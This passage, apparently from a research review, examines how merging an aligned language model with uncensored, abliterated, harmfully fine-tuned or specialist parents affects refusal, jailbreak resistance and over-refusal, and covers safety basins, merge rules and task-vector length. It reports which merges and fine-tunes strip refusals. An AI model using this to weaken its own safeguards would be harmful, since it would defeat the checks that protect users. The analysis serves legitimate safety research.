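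The mathematics parent had opposite effects on different bases. On Qwen and Llama it seemed to make the merge safer, with rates as low as 8% and 6%. Most of that gain comes from the judging artefact over copyright requests. HarmBench's own check for these requests looks for word-for-word reproduction of the protected text. It flagged none of the replies from the Qwen base or its mathematics merges, whereas the two judges had flagged 21% of them. Mathematics training probably had little effect on Qwen's safety.

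On Mistral, the same kind of mathematics training was as harmful as deliberately removing refusals. At full strength, both the mathematics adapter and the uncensored model had a harmful-response rate of 65%. The adapter also took effect at a lower share of the merge. At a share of 0.4, its rate was already 61%, 6 points above the baseline, compared with 57% for the uncensored model. If either parent was dominant on Mistral, it was the mathematics adapter, which people would be unlikely to screen for safety.

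### When the merge rule matters

Ma and colleagues found that the four merge rules agreed to within 3.5 points at each coefficient, and they concluded that the effect comes from the task vector, not the merge rule. But their experiments could hardly have shown otherwise, because each merge used only one task vector. In that case, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same formula, so the differences of up to 2.6 points between them are noise, and TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve.

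The rule matters much more when a merge combines several parents with different training. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested the reverse of the usual case by merging one safety adapter with four others, trained for mathematics, code, following instructions and multilingual text. They fine-tuned the adapters on small Qwen 3.5 models and repeated the merge with adapters from eight points in training, from a quarter of the optimal length to five times that length. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that the merged models refused, as a range over the eight points.

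| Merge rule | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 2.5–8.5 | 3.0–12.5 | 6.0–25.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 4.5–10.0 | 9.5–30.5 | 39.0–50.0 |
| TIES | 15.5–24.0 | 16.5–36.0 | 51.0–68.5 |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0–23.5 | 34.0–45.5 | 49.0–61.5 |

Simple averaging cuts every adapter's change to a fifth of its strength, and refusal mostly disappears. TIES can keep nearly all of a large change that only the safety adapter made. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that this happens with refusal, because refusal training changes a small, localised set of weights. Their results on training length fit this explanation. On the largest model, training all the adapters for five times the optimal length cut refusals from 25.5% to 6% under simple averaging but raised them from 53.5% to 64% under TIES.

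TIES does not select for safe changes, though, so the same mechanism could carry an unsafe parent's change through intact. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from SkillSafe-Bench's, provides some evidence for this. It proposes a merge rule and compares it with four existing ones on public models, merging a chat model with either a mathematics or a coding specialist. The table shows harmful-response rates on HarmBench for the existing rules. Breadcrumbs, like TIES, keeps only part of each task vector, and Model Stock is a variant of averaging. A dash marks a merge that could no longer follow instructions.

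| Parents | Parents' own rates | Midpoint | Task arithmetic | TIES | Breadcrumbs | Model Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B chat, maths | 21.5, 42.0 | 31.8 | 26.5 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3-8B chat, code | 21.5, 61.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 39.5 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-7B chat, maths | 54.8, 46.0 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 | – |
| WizardLM-13B chat, maths | 28.3, 45.8 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 39.5 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
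| WizardLM-13B chat, code | 28.3, 15.5 | 21.9 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.8 | – |

In four of the five rows, TIES gave a higher harmful-response rate than task arithmetic, and in the fifth they tied. But TIES was safer than SLERP in Hammoud and colleagues' Llama merges, so it is not the riskier rule in general. Ma, Liu and colleagues also tuned each rule's settings, so the midpoints are again only rough.

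When Llama was merged with the coding specialist, the rate ranged from 17% to 45% depending on the merging rule. The merge at 17% was safer than both parents and kept its coding ability, passing 47% of the tests in a set of programming problems, compared with 34% for its coding parent. The WizardLM merge at 20%, however, solved only 27% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 52% and 64% for its parents, so some of its apparent safety probably comes from lost ability.

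Several merges were worse than both parents, including all three usable Mistral merges, although the task arithmetic merge exceeded the worse parent by only a point. The last row is the oddest, because two fairly safe parents produced merges at 37% or more. The coding parent was weak even at code, scoring below the chat model. It may have given few harmful answers because it lacked the competence to answer most prompts well, and merging may have supplied that competence.

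### Merges that stayed safe

Some models merged from an aligned parent and a less safe one were almost as safe as the aligned parent. *BYOL* (2026) describes a method for teaching language models languages that have little text online, here Chichewa and Māori. The team trained specialists based on Google's Gemma 3, which did worse than Google's chat version on English tests of bias and toxicity. They then merged each specialist with the chat version, giving the specialist a share of about 0.6 because it balanced accuracy in the two languages.

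On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are better, the chat version with 4 billion parameters scored 81.5 and the Chichewa specialist scored 42.5. Their merge scored 77.6, compared with a proportional baseline of 58.1. Although the specialist had most of the weight, the merge's score fell only a tenth of the way from the chat version's to the specialist's. The Māori merge did slightly better, and at 12 billion parameters both merges matched the chat version. On another test, which measures how often a model continues a text in a toxic way, the Chichewa specialist scored 4.8%, the chat version 0.4% and the merge 1.4%, less than half the baseline of 3.0%.

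None of these tests requires the model to refuse anything, and all of them are in English. *BYOL* cautions that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. However, the merged models kept most of the Chichewa gains, so they did not stay safe by discarding what the specialist had learned.

Another kind of merge with Gemma 3 became less safe on the same test, ToxiGen. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with the pretrained base models they came from, which were the less safe parents. As the base model's share grew, the ToxiGen score fell and settled near the base model's own level, roughly 43% to 60%. *BYOL* also used an aligned parent from the Gemma 3 family, and its outcome was different most likely because both of its parents had learned to follow instructions, while the base models here had no instruction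 tuning.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that such a merge poses no new risk because it is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The paper's measurements fit this claim, and scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. But the claim is doubtful as a general rule, because the seven-parent merge and several of the WizardLM merges were less safe than any of their parents, and nothing in the arithmetic of merging prevents this when one parent is a pretrained model.

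Ma and colleagues also merged two adapters trained on harmless data into Qwen, each at a share of 0.6. A coding adapter moved the harmful-response rate from 20% to 24%, which is within the margin of error. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a broad collection of everyday instructions, raised it modestly, to 28%.

### Resistance to attack

All of these rates come from plain requests. Ma and colleagues also measured how often automated attacks that disguise or alter the request succeeded, and the results had little relation to the rates for plain requests. They used 50 requests in the attack tests, so each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

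The Qwen and Llama base models had similar harmful-response rates on plain requests, at 24% and 20%. Under the first attack, Qwen's rate doubled to 48%, while Llama's rose to 22%. The rates for Qwen's mathematics merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while those for Llama's stayed at 12% or less. Mistral's rate, already 50%, did not change.

A second attack was stronger, and the team tested it on more base models. The table shows the rates for plain requests and for this attack, with the added parent at a share of 0.6.

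| Base model | Test | Base alone | With maths parent | With uncensored parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 20 | 10 | 46 |
| | Attack | 76 | 70 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plain | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| | Attack | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| | Attack | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Phi-4-mini | Plain | 12 | 14 | 42 |
| | Attack | 16 | 14 | 72 |

Gemma was the safest base model on plain requests, but the attack succeeded against it 64% of the time even before merging, and its merges inherited that weakness. The smaller Qwen model's merges also inherited their weakness from the base. Adding an uncensored parent did not measurably increase it, because the attack already succeeded against the base three times in four, leaving little room for it to get worse. The attack succeeded against Llama's mathematics merges only 22% to 24% of the time.

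Phi-4-mini's base resisted the attack, and so did its merge with the mathematics parent, but merging it with the uncensored parent raised the attack's success rate from 16% to 72%. Ma and colleagues emphasise that a merged model's fragility often comes from its base. This is true for Qwen and Gemma, but in Phi-4-mini the unsafe parent destroyed robustness that the base had. The Phi-4-mini result comes from one model and 50 requests, but a gap of 56 points is far too large to be chance.

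### What depends on the unsafe parent and what on the base

Keeping the base model fixed while changing the parent can separate their influences. Ma and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge three uncensored models into Qwen2.5-7B, each at a share of 0.6. The three models had similar harmful-response rates before merging.

| Uncensored parent | Its own rate | Proportional baseline | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
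| The abliterated model from the grid | 61 | 44 | 46 |
| Orion, made by further training | 63 | 46 | 47 |
| Josiefied v2, abliterated by another developer | 68 | 49 | 62 |

The first two merges were close to proportional, although their makers had removed the refusals in different ways. The third parent, Josiefied v2, was only 5 to 7 points worse than the others, but its merge was 15 or 16 points worse, well above the baseline. Only its unsafe behaviour was dominant. Josiefied v2 may comply by a much wider margin, which is barely reflected in harmful-response rates. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the parent's strength, not to how closely its changes align with a direction associated with refusal. The label "uncensored" is therefore a poor predictor of a merge's safety, and a parent's own harmful-response rate is not much better. A fourth model, an earlier version of Josiefied,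 had the same label but answered barely more harmful requests than Qwen itself, and merging it in did no damage.

The spread is even wider when the base changes but the kind of parent stays the same. Across the six bases in SkillSafe-Bench, task-arithmetic merges with an uncensored parent at a share of 0.6 ranged from 14% on Gemma to 59% on Mistral. Most of this ordering existed before the merge, since Gemma started at 2% and Mistral at 48%. But the increase also varied, from 11 points on Mistral to 30 on Phi-4-mini, and a low starting rate did not prevent a large increase. Each base had its own uncensored version, so some of this variation comes from differences between the parents.

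Mistral's results in three studies are the clearest sign that the base model matters. Hammoud and colleagues' Mistral merges fell below their parents' midpoint, Ma, Liu and colleagues' were worse than both parents, and in SkillSafe-Bench a mathematics adapter was enough to undo much of the model's refusal. Llama did better each time. Its merges beat the midpoint in the first study, stayed between their parents or below them in the second, and diluted the uncensored parent at every share in the third. This pattern is not a controlled result, because the two families differ in more than their safety training and the studies used different versions of each.

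The aligned parent in these merges may have been only weakly aligned. Hammoud and colleagues treated Mistral as aligned because it answered 91.5% of the BeaverTails requests safely. On the harder requests in HarmBench, the Mistral chat models in the other two studies complied about half the time. Many of their refusals were presumably marginal, so a merge partner did not have to be very unsafe to turn them into compliance.

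## Safety along the straight line between two models

Most of the merges described so far use only a few different shares. To find out where between an aligned parent and an unsafe one a model stops refusing, researchers measure many merges at closely spaced shares. If θ_aligned and θ_other are the weights of the two models, every linear merge of them lies on the path:

θ(s) = (1−s)θ_aligned + sθ_other

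Here s is the other model's share of the merge. The merge is the aligned model at s = 0 and the other model at s = 1. Values of s outside this range extrapolate past one model, away from the other.

Researchers then plot the harmful-response rate against s. If the rate follows the proportional baseline, the plot is a straight line. If the rate stays flat near the aligned model and rises only later, a small share of the unsafe parent does little harm. If it rises sharply near the aligned model, even a small share is dangerous.

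The same method works with the aligned model alone, by moving its weights in a random direction. The best-known result in this area comes from this version, although merging never moves weights in a random direction.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B). They scaled the changes to each layer, so a step of 0.1 altered every layer by a tenth of its size. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful.

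All four models kept refusing at small steps, but beyond a certain distance their safety disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues named the safe region around each model its safety basin. By contrast, Llama-2's accuracy in three school and university subjects changed gradually along a random direction, and in algebra it peaked some distance away from the original model.

Counting refusal phrases wrongly scores gibberish as harmful, because gibberish contains none. Llama-2 produced gibberish at a step of 0.5, but its text stayed fluent up to a step of about 0.4, beyond the point where it had stopped refusing. Scoring replies with the Llama Guard 2 judge instead produced a basin of similar shape. The basin can be asymmetrical. When asked for a tutorial on computer viruses, Llama-2 complied fluently at a step of 0.25 in one direction but still refused at the same distance in the opposite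 direction.

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin in a score called VISAGE. They change the weights by random amounts of up to half of each layer's size, measure the harmful-response rate each time and subtract it from 100. VISAGE is the average of these differences, and a higher score means that models with nearby weights are safer. The average leaves out any point where the harmful-response rate has reached 100%, so it reflects the depth of the basin more than its width.

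The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. Removing the default prompt cut an older Mistral-7B model's score from 74 to 21, although its weights had not changed. A basin therefore depends on the prompt and the test as well as the model.

### How harmful fine-tuning leaves the basin

Peng and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on small sets of harmful examples. The original model answered almost none of the AdvBench requests. After training on 10, 50 and 100 examples, it gave harmful answers to 90%, 91% and 100% of a subset of 80 AdvBench requests, and to 85%, 90% and 95% of all 520. In their plot, the model moved further from its starting point with each pass through the 100 examples and ended outside the basin.

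Training the original model on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones gave a harmful-response rate of 0.2%, or one request in 520, which is no higher than before training. On the plot, this model lies inside the basin. The safe examples changed the course of training, so the result does not show that averaging a harmful fine-tuned model with a safe one would also produce a model inside the basin.

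VISAGE is meant to predict how well a model will withstand such training, but the evidence for this is weak. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna (85 to 73) and was safer after the same fine-tuning, but the differences on the 520 requests were only one to four points, and most of the rates had a margin of error of about three points. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

### Why the drop looks like a step

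In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random changes to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for safety. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the general knowledge basin, while the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much smaller than the general knowledge basin, which fits Mistral's poor record in merges.

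Part of the explanation is how the tests are scored. Chen and colleagues found basins mainly when they marked each written answer as right or wrong. The curves were smooth when they scored the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This would be expected if the logits change gradually and the answer flips only when one option overtakes another. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the basins, because inside a basin the models often reworded their solutions and still reached the right answer. Model size matters too, since a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had smooth curves even under pass-or-fail scoring.

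These findings weaken the contrast that Peng and colleagues drew between safety and capability, which they based on one model and three subjects. Users still experience the drop, because they see the model's answer rather than the probabilities behind it.

Other traits can change suddenly in actual merges. *M2A* (2026) describes adding a reasoning model's task vector to a model trained to act as an agent. At low coefficients, the merged model's reasoning stayed about as short as the agent's, but as the coefficient increased, it jumped to nearly the maximum length allowed. The pattern was similar under task arithmetic, SLERP, TIES and DARE.

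### Random directions and harmful ones

A basin in random directions is weak evidence about merges, because fine-tuning doesn't move a model in a random direction. Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact when the changes have a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. But in the most damaging direction they found, all the models lost every tested ability at the shortest distance plotted.

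Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues compared three directions from Qwen2.5-7B, scaled to equal length. Safety held up about as well towards Qwen's own long-context version as it did in random directions. The basin was narrower and its edge sharper towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Safety collapsed quickly towards a model they had trained for just ten steps on harmful examples, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

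Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *AsFT*. They defined an alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base, and compared how far a model could move along that direction and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning before its safety failed. Llama-2-7B could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one, Qwen-2-7B 44 times as far and Gemma-2-9B 67 times as far. They call the result a narrow safety basin.

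Their explanation is less convincing than their measurements. They stress that harmful fine-tuning moves a model almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it, with a similarity of 0.0085, and models can move far along those without losing their safety, so being perpendicular to alignment cannot be what makes a direction dangerous. Penalising perpendicular movement during fine-tuning did reduce harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% in their standard test. However, that penalty restrains movement in nearly every direction, including the harmful one, so it can work even if the explanation is wrong.

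Safety can also change abruptly when the path starts from an unsafe model. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) took a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on database queries and 100 harmful examples, and added a safety correction to its weights, scaled by a coefficient. The harmful-response rate stayed fairly high at small coefficients and dropped sharply to near zero once the coefficient passed 0.8. Because the correction is not a whole parent model, the 0.8 can't be read as a parent's share of the merge.

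### From a chat model back to its base

A chat model can also be merged with the pretrained model it came from, which has had no safety training but was not trained to be harmful either. Peng and colleagues measured refusal rates along the line between the two models for Llama-2-7B and found that the rate was flat near the chat model. Their score for the pretrained model is unreliable because, when given the chat model's prompt format, it sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the keyword test wrongly counted the repetition as a refusal.

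*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports a very different curve near the chat end. It gives safety scores at nine shares for each of two models. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen, the toxicity test, but lower scores are safer on WMDP because it tests hazardous knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons.

| Base's share | Gemma ToxiGen | Qwen ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen WMDP |
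|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chat version) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| 0.1 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.3 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.9 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| 1 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |

Giving the base model a share of 0.1 lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points for Gemma and 25 points for Qwen. A drop proportional to that share would have left scores of 82.1 and 80.6, so the base, which is the less safe parent, had much more influence than its share. In these results, the region around the chat model where safety stays flat is very small or absent.

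Gemma's result may differ from Llama-2's because the tests were different. Refusing a request for a virus tutorial and scoring well on ToxiGen are separate abilities, and a change in weights can damage one without damaging the other. Gemma also scored exactly 43.2 on ToxiGen at the pretrained end and at three neighbouring shares, which could mean that these models were responding to nearly every item in the same way. If so, the flat part of the curve reflects failure at the test more than a steady level of toxicity.

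The WMDP scores barely changed, which is unsurprising because Gemma's chat version had about as much of the tested knowledge as its pretrained base. Safety training had not removed that knowledge, so there was none for merging to restore. Safety training mostly teaches a model when to withhold information, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* did not test whether the merged models refused harmful requests.

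### Is a merge at least as safe as its base?

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that such merges add no new risk. This argument requires the merges to be at least as safe as the base, which the paper does not prove, and its measurements include small exceptions. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored worse than the Gemma base on WMDP. These differences are small enough to be noise, but the safety claim is still only an observation that holds approximately for two models on two tests.

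The claim can be proved for a very simple case, in which averaging the weights averages the logits exactly and a model can only refuse or comply. The merged model's refusal rate must then lie between those of its parents, so it cannot be less safe than the base.

Real models have more options, and the guarantee fails with just three. As in the snack example, a merge can favour an answer that neither parent usually gives. For example, if the chat model refuses 90% of the time, its pretrained base rambles 90% of the time, and each complies 9.9% of the time, then an equal merge complies 62% of the time. These numbers are invented, but pretrained models do often ramble where a chat model would answer, and rambling counts as safe on a harmfulness test.

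Another problem with the argument about new risk is that a merge can be much more capable than its base. The Gemma merge with equal shares of both models had almost the same ToxiGen score as the pretrained model, but it followed 47.5% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 19.4% for the pretrained model, and solved 43% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 16%. A model that scores no better on safety than its base but follows instructions much better could be more useful to someone with harmful aims. The paper urges thorough safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

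### Going past the aligned model

If moving towards safety-trained weights makes a model safer, moving beyond them might make it safer still. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using small language models trained on artificial strings in which some combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe. They safety-trained these models in three ways: on examples of refusals, on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and by unlearning, which also trains the model away from the unwanted answers. They then multiplied the change in weights by coefficients from 0 to 1.5, where 1 gives the safety-trained model.

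The models trained only on examples of refusals had been the least robust, and going past 1 made them more resistant to attacks while they still did well on safe inputs. The models trained with DPO or unlearning did not gain in the same way. Jain and colleagues also moved in a straight line from a model trained on refusals to one made safe by unlearning, and the success rate of attacks fell gradually along the way.

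In a real model, Jain and colleagues measured only internal activations. The activations for safe and unsafe requests moved steadily further apart between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and for some distance beyond. The model's answers could still change either gradually or suddenly, so this result does not show which happens with refusals.

Extrapolation soon makes larger models worse. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* increased the chat version's coefficient from 1.1 to 2.0, the share of instructions followed correctly fell from 75% to 10%, and accuracy on the hard mathematics problems fell from 55% to under 1%. *Safety at One Shot* found that its correction made the model refuse too many harmless requests once the coefficient exceeded 1.2.

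### When a small share of an unsafe parent is harmless

A merge with share s of an unsafe parent moves the aligned model a fraction s of the way towards that parent. If the parent lies at distance D, and the aligned model can move a distance r in that direction before its refusals fail, the merge stays safe while s is below r/D. With r = 1 and D = 5, the limit is a share of 0.2. For a parent four times as far away in the same direction, at D = 20, the limit would be 0.05.

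There is no universal safe share because r and D both vary. *AsFT* shows that r depends strongly on the direction and the model, while D depends on how the unsafe parent was trained. The limit also describes a single sharp threshold, but different requests usually have different thresholds. In SkillSafe-Bench, giving an uncensored parent a share of 0.2 raised Llama's harmful-response rate by only two points, but the rate kept rising at every larger share.

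Training on harmless data can also shrink the aligned parent's basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 ordinary instructions, chosen in three ways, and measured VISAGE and the harmful-response rate before and after.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B harmful | Llama-3.1-8B VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B harmful |
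|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Those with moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Those with the largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Training examples with large gradients change a model's weights the most. Bach and colleagues found that these were often short-answer tasks, whose answers differ most from a chat model's usual style. After training on moderate-gradient examples, Llama's harmful-response rate rose by less than two points, while its VISAGE score fell by eight. A parent model trained this way may look almost as safe as before but become unsafe when merged with a smaller share of an unsafe model. None of these studies tested this prediction by merging models, and a score based on random directions may not apply to the direction toward a particular parent.

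There is one mathematical guarantee, but it is far too weak to give a usable threshold. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's safety after any fine-tuning, in terms of the total distance d that the weights have moved:

safety after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(safety before) − d/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and both safety rates are averages over copies of the model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use a σ of 0.003, at which the noisy copies are safe at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed rate falls to 50% at a distance of 0.0038, whereas the noise itself moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 250. If an unsafe parent lay at a distance of 1, the guarantee would drop to 50% once that parent's share of the merge reached 0.4%. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose. In practice a model usually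 stays safe at much greater distances, because the bound has to allow for the worst possible direction.

Measuring a few points on the line and fitting a curve is more practical, but it works less well for safety than for overall performance. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) used eight existing fine-tunes of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. It measured every fine-tune and every equal merge of two, 36 models per family, and fitted a quadratic formula to the results. For 150 new merges in each family, the formula predicted the average score over five kinds of test to within about two points for Gemma and one for Llama. But for the Gemma merge it ranked best, the formula predicted a HarmBench safety score of 96.0, and the measured score was 84.4.

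The Llama merge that the formula picked lies on a straight line between two fine-tunes, an instruction-following model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety-trained one with a weight of 0.3. These parents scored 71.6 and 54.7 for safety, respectively, which gives a weighted average of 66.5 as the baseline. The merge scored 81.2, higher than either parent, so mixing in a less safe model doesn't always reduce safety.

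## How the size and direction of a fine-tune decide what is inherited

A parent's share sets what fraction of its task vector goes into the merge, but task vectors vary widely in length, so two parents with equal shares can move the merged model by very different amounts. Direction also matters, because a small change that weakens refusal can do more harm than a large change that only teaches mathematics.

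### Equal shares without equal influence

Suppose two task vectors are perpendicular, with lengths of 4.5 and 1. Averaging halves both, so the result has components of 2.25 and 0.5 and a length of √(2.25² + 0.5²), or about 2.3. Its cosine similarity is 0.98 with the longer vector and 0.22 with the shorter one.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) prove in *DisTaC* that if two task vectors are perpendicular and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, the merged vector has a cosine of 1/√(1+δ²) with the longer and δ/√(1+δ²) with the shorter. Task vectors from different fine-tunes are usually close to perpendicular, so the formula fits most merges. They conclude that the merged model behaves like the parent with the longer vector and loses the other parent's skill.

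Averaging two fine-tunes halves the smaller weight change, however large the other is, and in the linear approximation it also halves that change's effect on the logits. The larger change overrides the smaller one only on prompts where both affect the same choice. For example, if the smaller fine-tune raises an answer's logit by 4 and the larger one lowers it by 18, their average lowers it by 7. On a prompt that the larger fine-tune does not affect, the average still raises the logit by 2.

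In practice, a large difference in the length of task vectors does harm merges. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on eight tasks and found that a tenfold higher learning rate made the task vectors five to seven times as long. When one of the eight merged parents was trained at the higher rate, average accuracy fell from 78% to 72% of the parents' own under task arithmetic, and from 82% to 66% under TIES. Making all eight parents less confident in their answers did more harm, cutting the TIES score to 62%. They recommend shrinking the long vector rather than stretching the short ones, because tripling a short vector's length left the model worse than before fine-tuning. They also recommend briefly retraining the shrunken parent to recover its skill. *Task Alignment* (2026), also on vision models, proposes a simpler baseline that shrinks every vector to the length of the shortest.

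The training method can create a much larger gap in task vector length. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, trained the same base model on the same mathematics data with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The task vector from supervised fine-tuning was about 30 times as long as the one from reinforcement learning. The supervised parent dominated plain merges, although the shorter vector carried valuable reasoning skills. An aligned parent trained by reinforcement learning could be at the same disadvantage when merged with an unsafe parent trained on examples, but these experiments did not test safety.

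Yuan and colleagues also found that the two vectors had opposite signs on 45% of the weights, which they call severe interference. But two unrelated vectors would have opposite signs on about half, so 45% is not unusually high. The difference in the vectors' lengths is a more convincing explanation.

### How TIES can widen the gap

TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), can give a long task vector even more influence. The table shows TIES applied to four invented weights. The two vectors are perpendicular, with lengths of 4.51 and 0.99, and trimming resets the smallest change in each to zero.

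| Weight | Long vector | Short vector | Average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| 2 | +3.0 | +0.6 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 3 | +1.5 | −0.1 (trimmed) | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +0.3 (trimmed) | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

On weight 1 the two changes have opposite signs. The positive change is larger, so TIES discards the −0.6 and keeps the +3.0 in full. On weight 2 the signs match, so TIES averages the changes. On weights 3 and 4 only one change remains after trimming, and TIES keeps it at full strength because it ignores zeros when averaging.

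The plain average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the long vector and 0.21 with the short one. The TIES merge has similarities of 0.97 and −0.16, so it points slightly away from the short vector. The sign-selection step causes this, because the larger change almost always determines the sign. Trimming does not favour the long vector, since TIES keeps the same proportion of each. On weight 4, trimming even protected the short vector's change.

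This protection could be considerable in a real model. Yadav and colleagues' default setting keeps the largest 20% of changes in each vector. If the positions of the changes kept in each vector were unrelated, four in five of the short vector's remaining changes would fall where the long vector was reset to zero. A short parent is most at risk under TIES when its important changes fall on the same weights as the long parent's.

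### A refusing model merged with a grading one

Choudhary and colleagues found a case in which the parent trained to refuse had the longer vector. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT. One learned from about 9,000 examples to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm. The other learned from 262,000 examples to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

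Both models were trained at the same learning rate for three passes through their data, so the refusing model received about 29 times as many updates. Its task vector was four to five times as long in every layer, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the other model. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. All merges weighted the models equally. The table gives percentages.

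| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Proportional baseline | 38.9 | 44.4 | 86.9 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

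Refusal was clearly dominant, with retention between 0.92 and 0.97, so a safety trait can dominate a merge just as a harmful one can. Grading almost disappeared. The merges scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four levels, presumably because many of their replies contained no grade.

The merges also inherited the refusing parent's excessive caution, refusing 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the base model. TIES and DARE-TIES damaged grading the most. This fits the worked example, because the refusing parent's sign prevailed in 73.5% of conflicts.

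### Was size the cause?

To test whether the refusing model dominated because it had more training data, Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The smaller training set cut the number of large weight changes about 40-fold.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Retrained refusing parent | 0.4 | 77.0 |
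| Linear merge | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP merge | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES merge | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 20.0 | 29.2 |

Choudhary and colleagues interpret these results as causal evidence that size matters, mainly because DARE-TIES reversed, recovering some grading and losing most of its refusals. The results under the other three rules contradict this. Refusal stayed well above its 39% baseline, and grading got slightly worse, although a smaller gap should have improved it. Even under DARE-TIES, both traits fell below their baselines, so neither parent dominated. The retrained model also refused less before merging (77% instead of 88%), which could explain some of the drop in refusals. They suggest rescaling the original vectors to equal length as a cleaner test, but leave it to future work.

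Grading may be easier to lose because the base model almost never produces a correct grade, whereas it already refuses 29% of jailbreaks. Halving the grading parent's change may leave too little of it to produce grades, whatever the other parent contributes. Merging the grading parent equally with the untouched base would test this.

Attention heads are the components that carry information between words. Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of heads that each model needed to keep its performance. The linear merge still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusing parent had needed, but just 13 of the 30 that only the grading parent had needed. With matched data this imbalance largely disappeared, yet grading still failed. The gap in size may therefore explain which heads survived, but not why the merge lost the grading skill.

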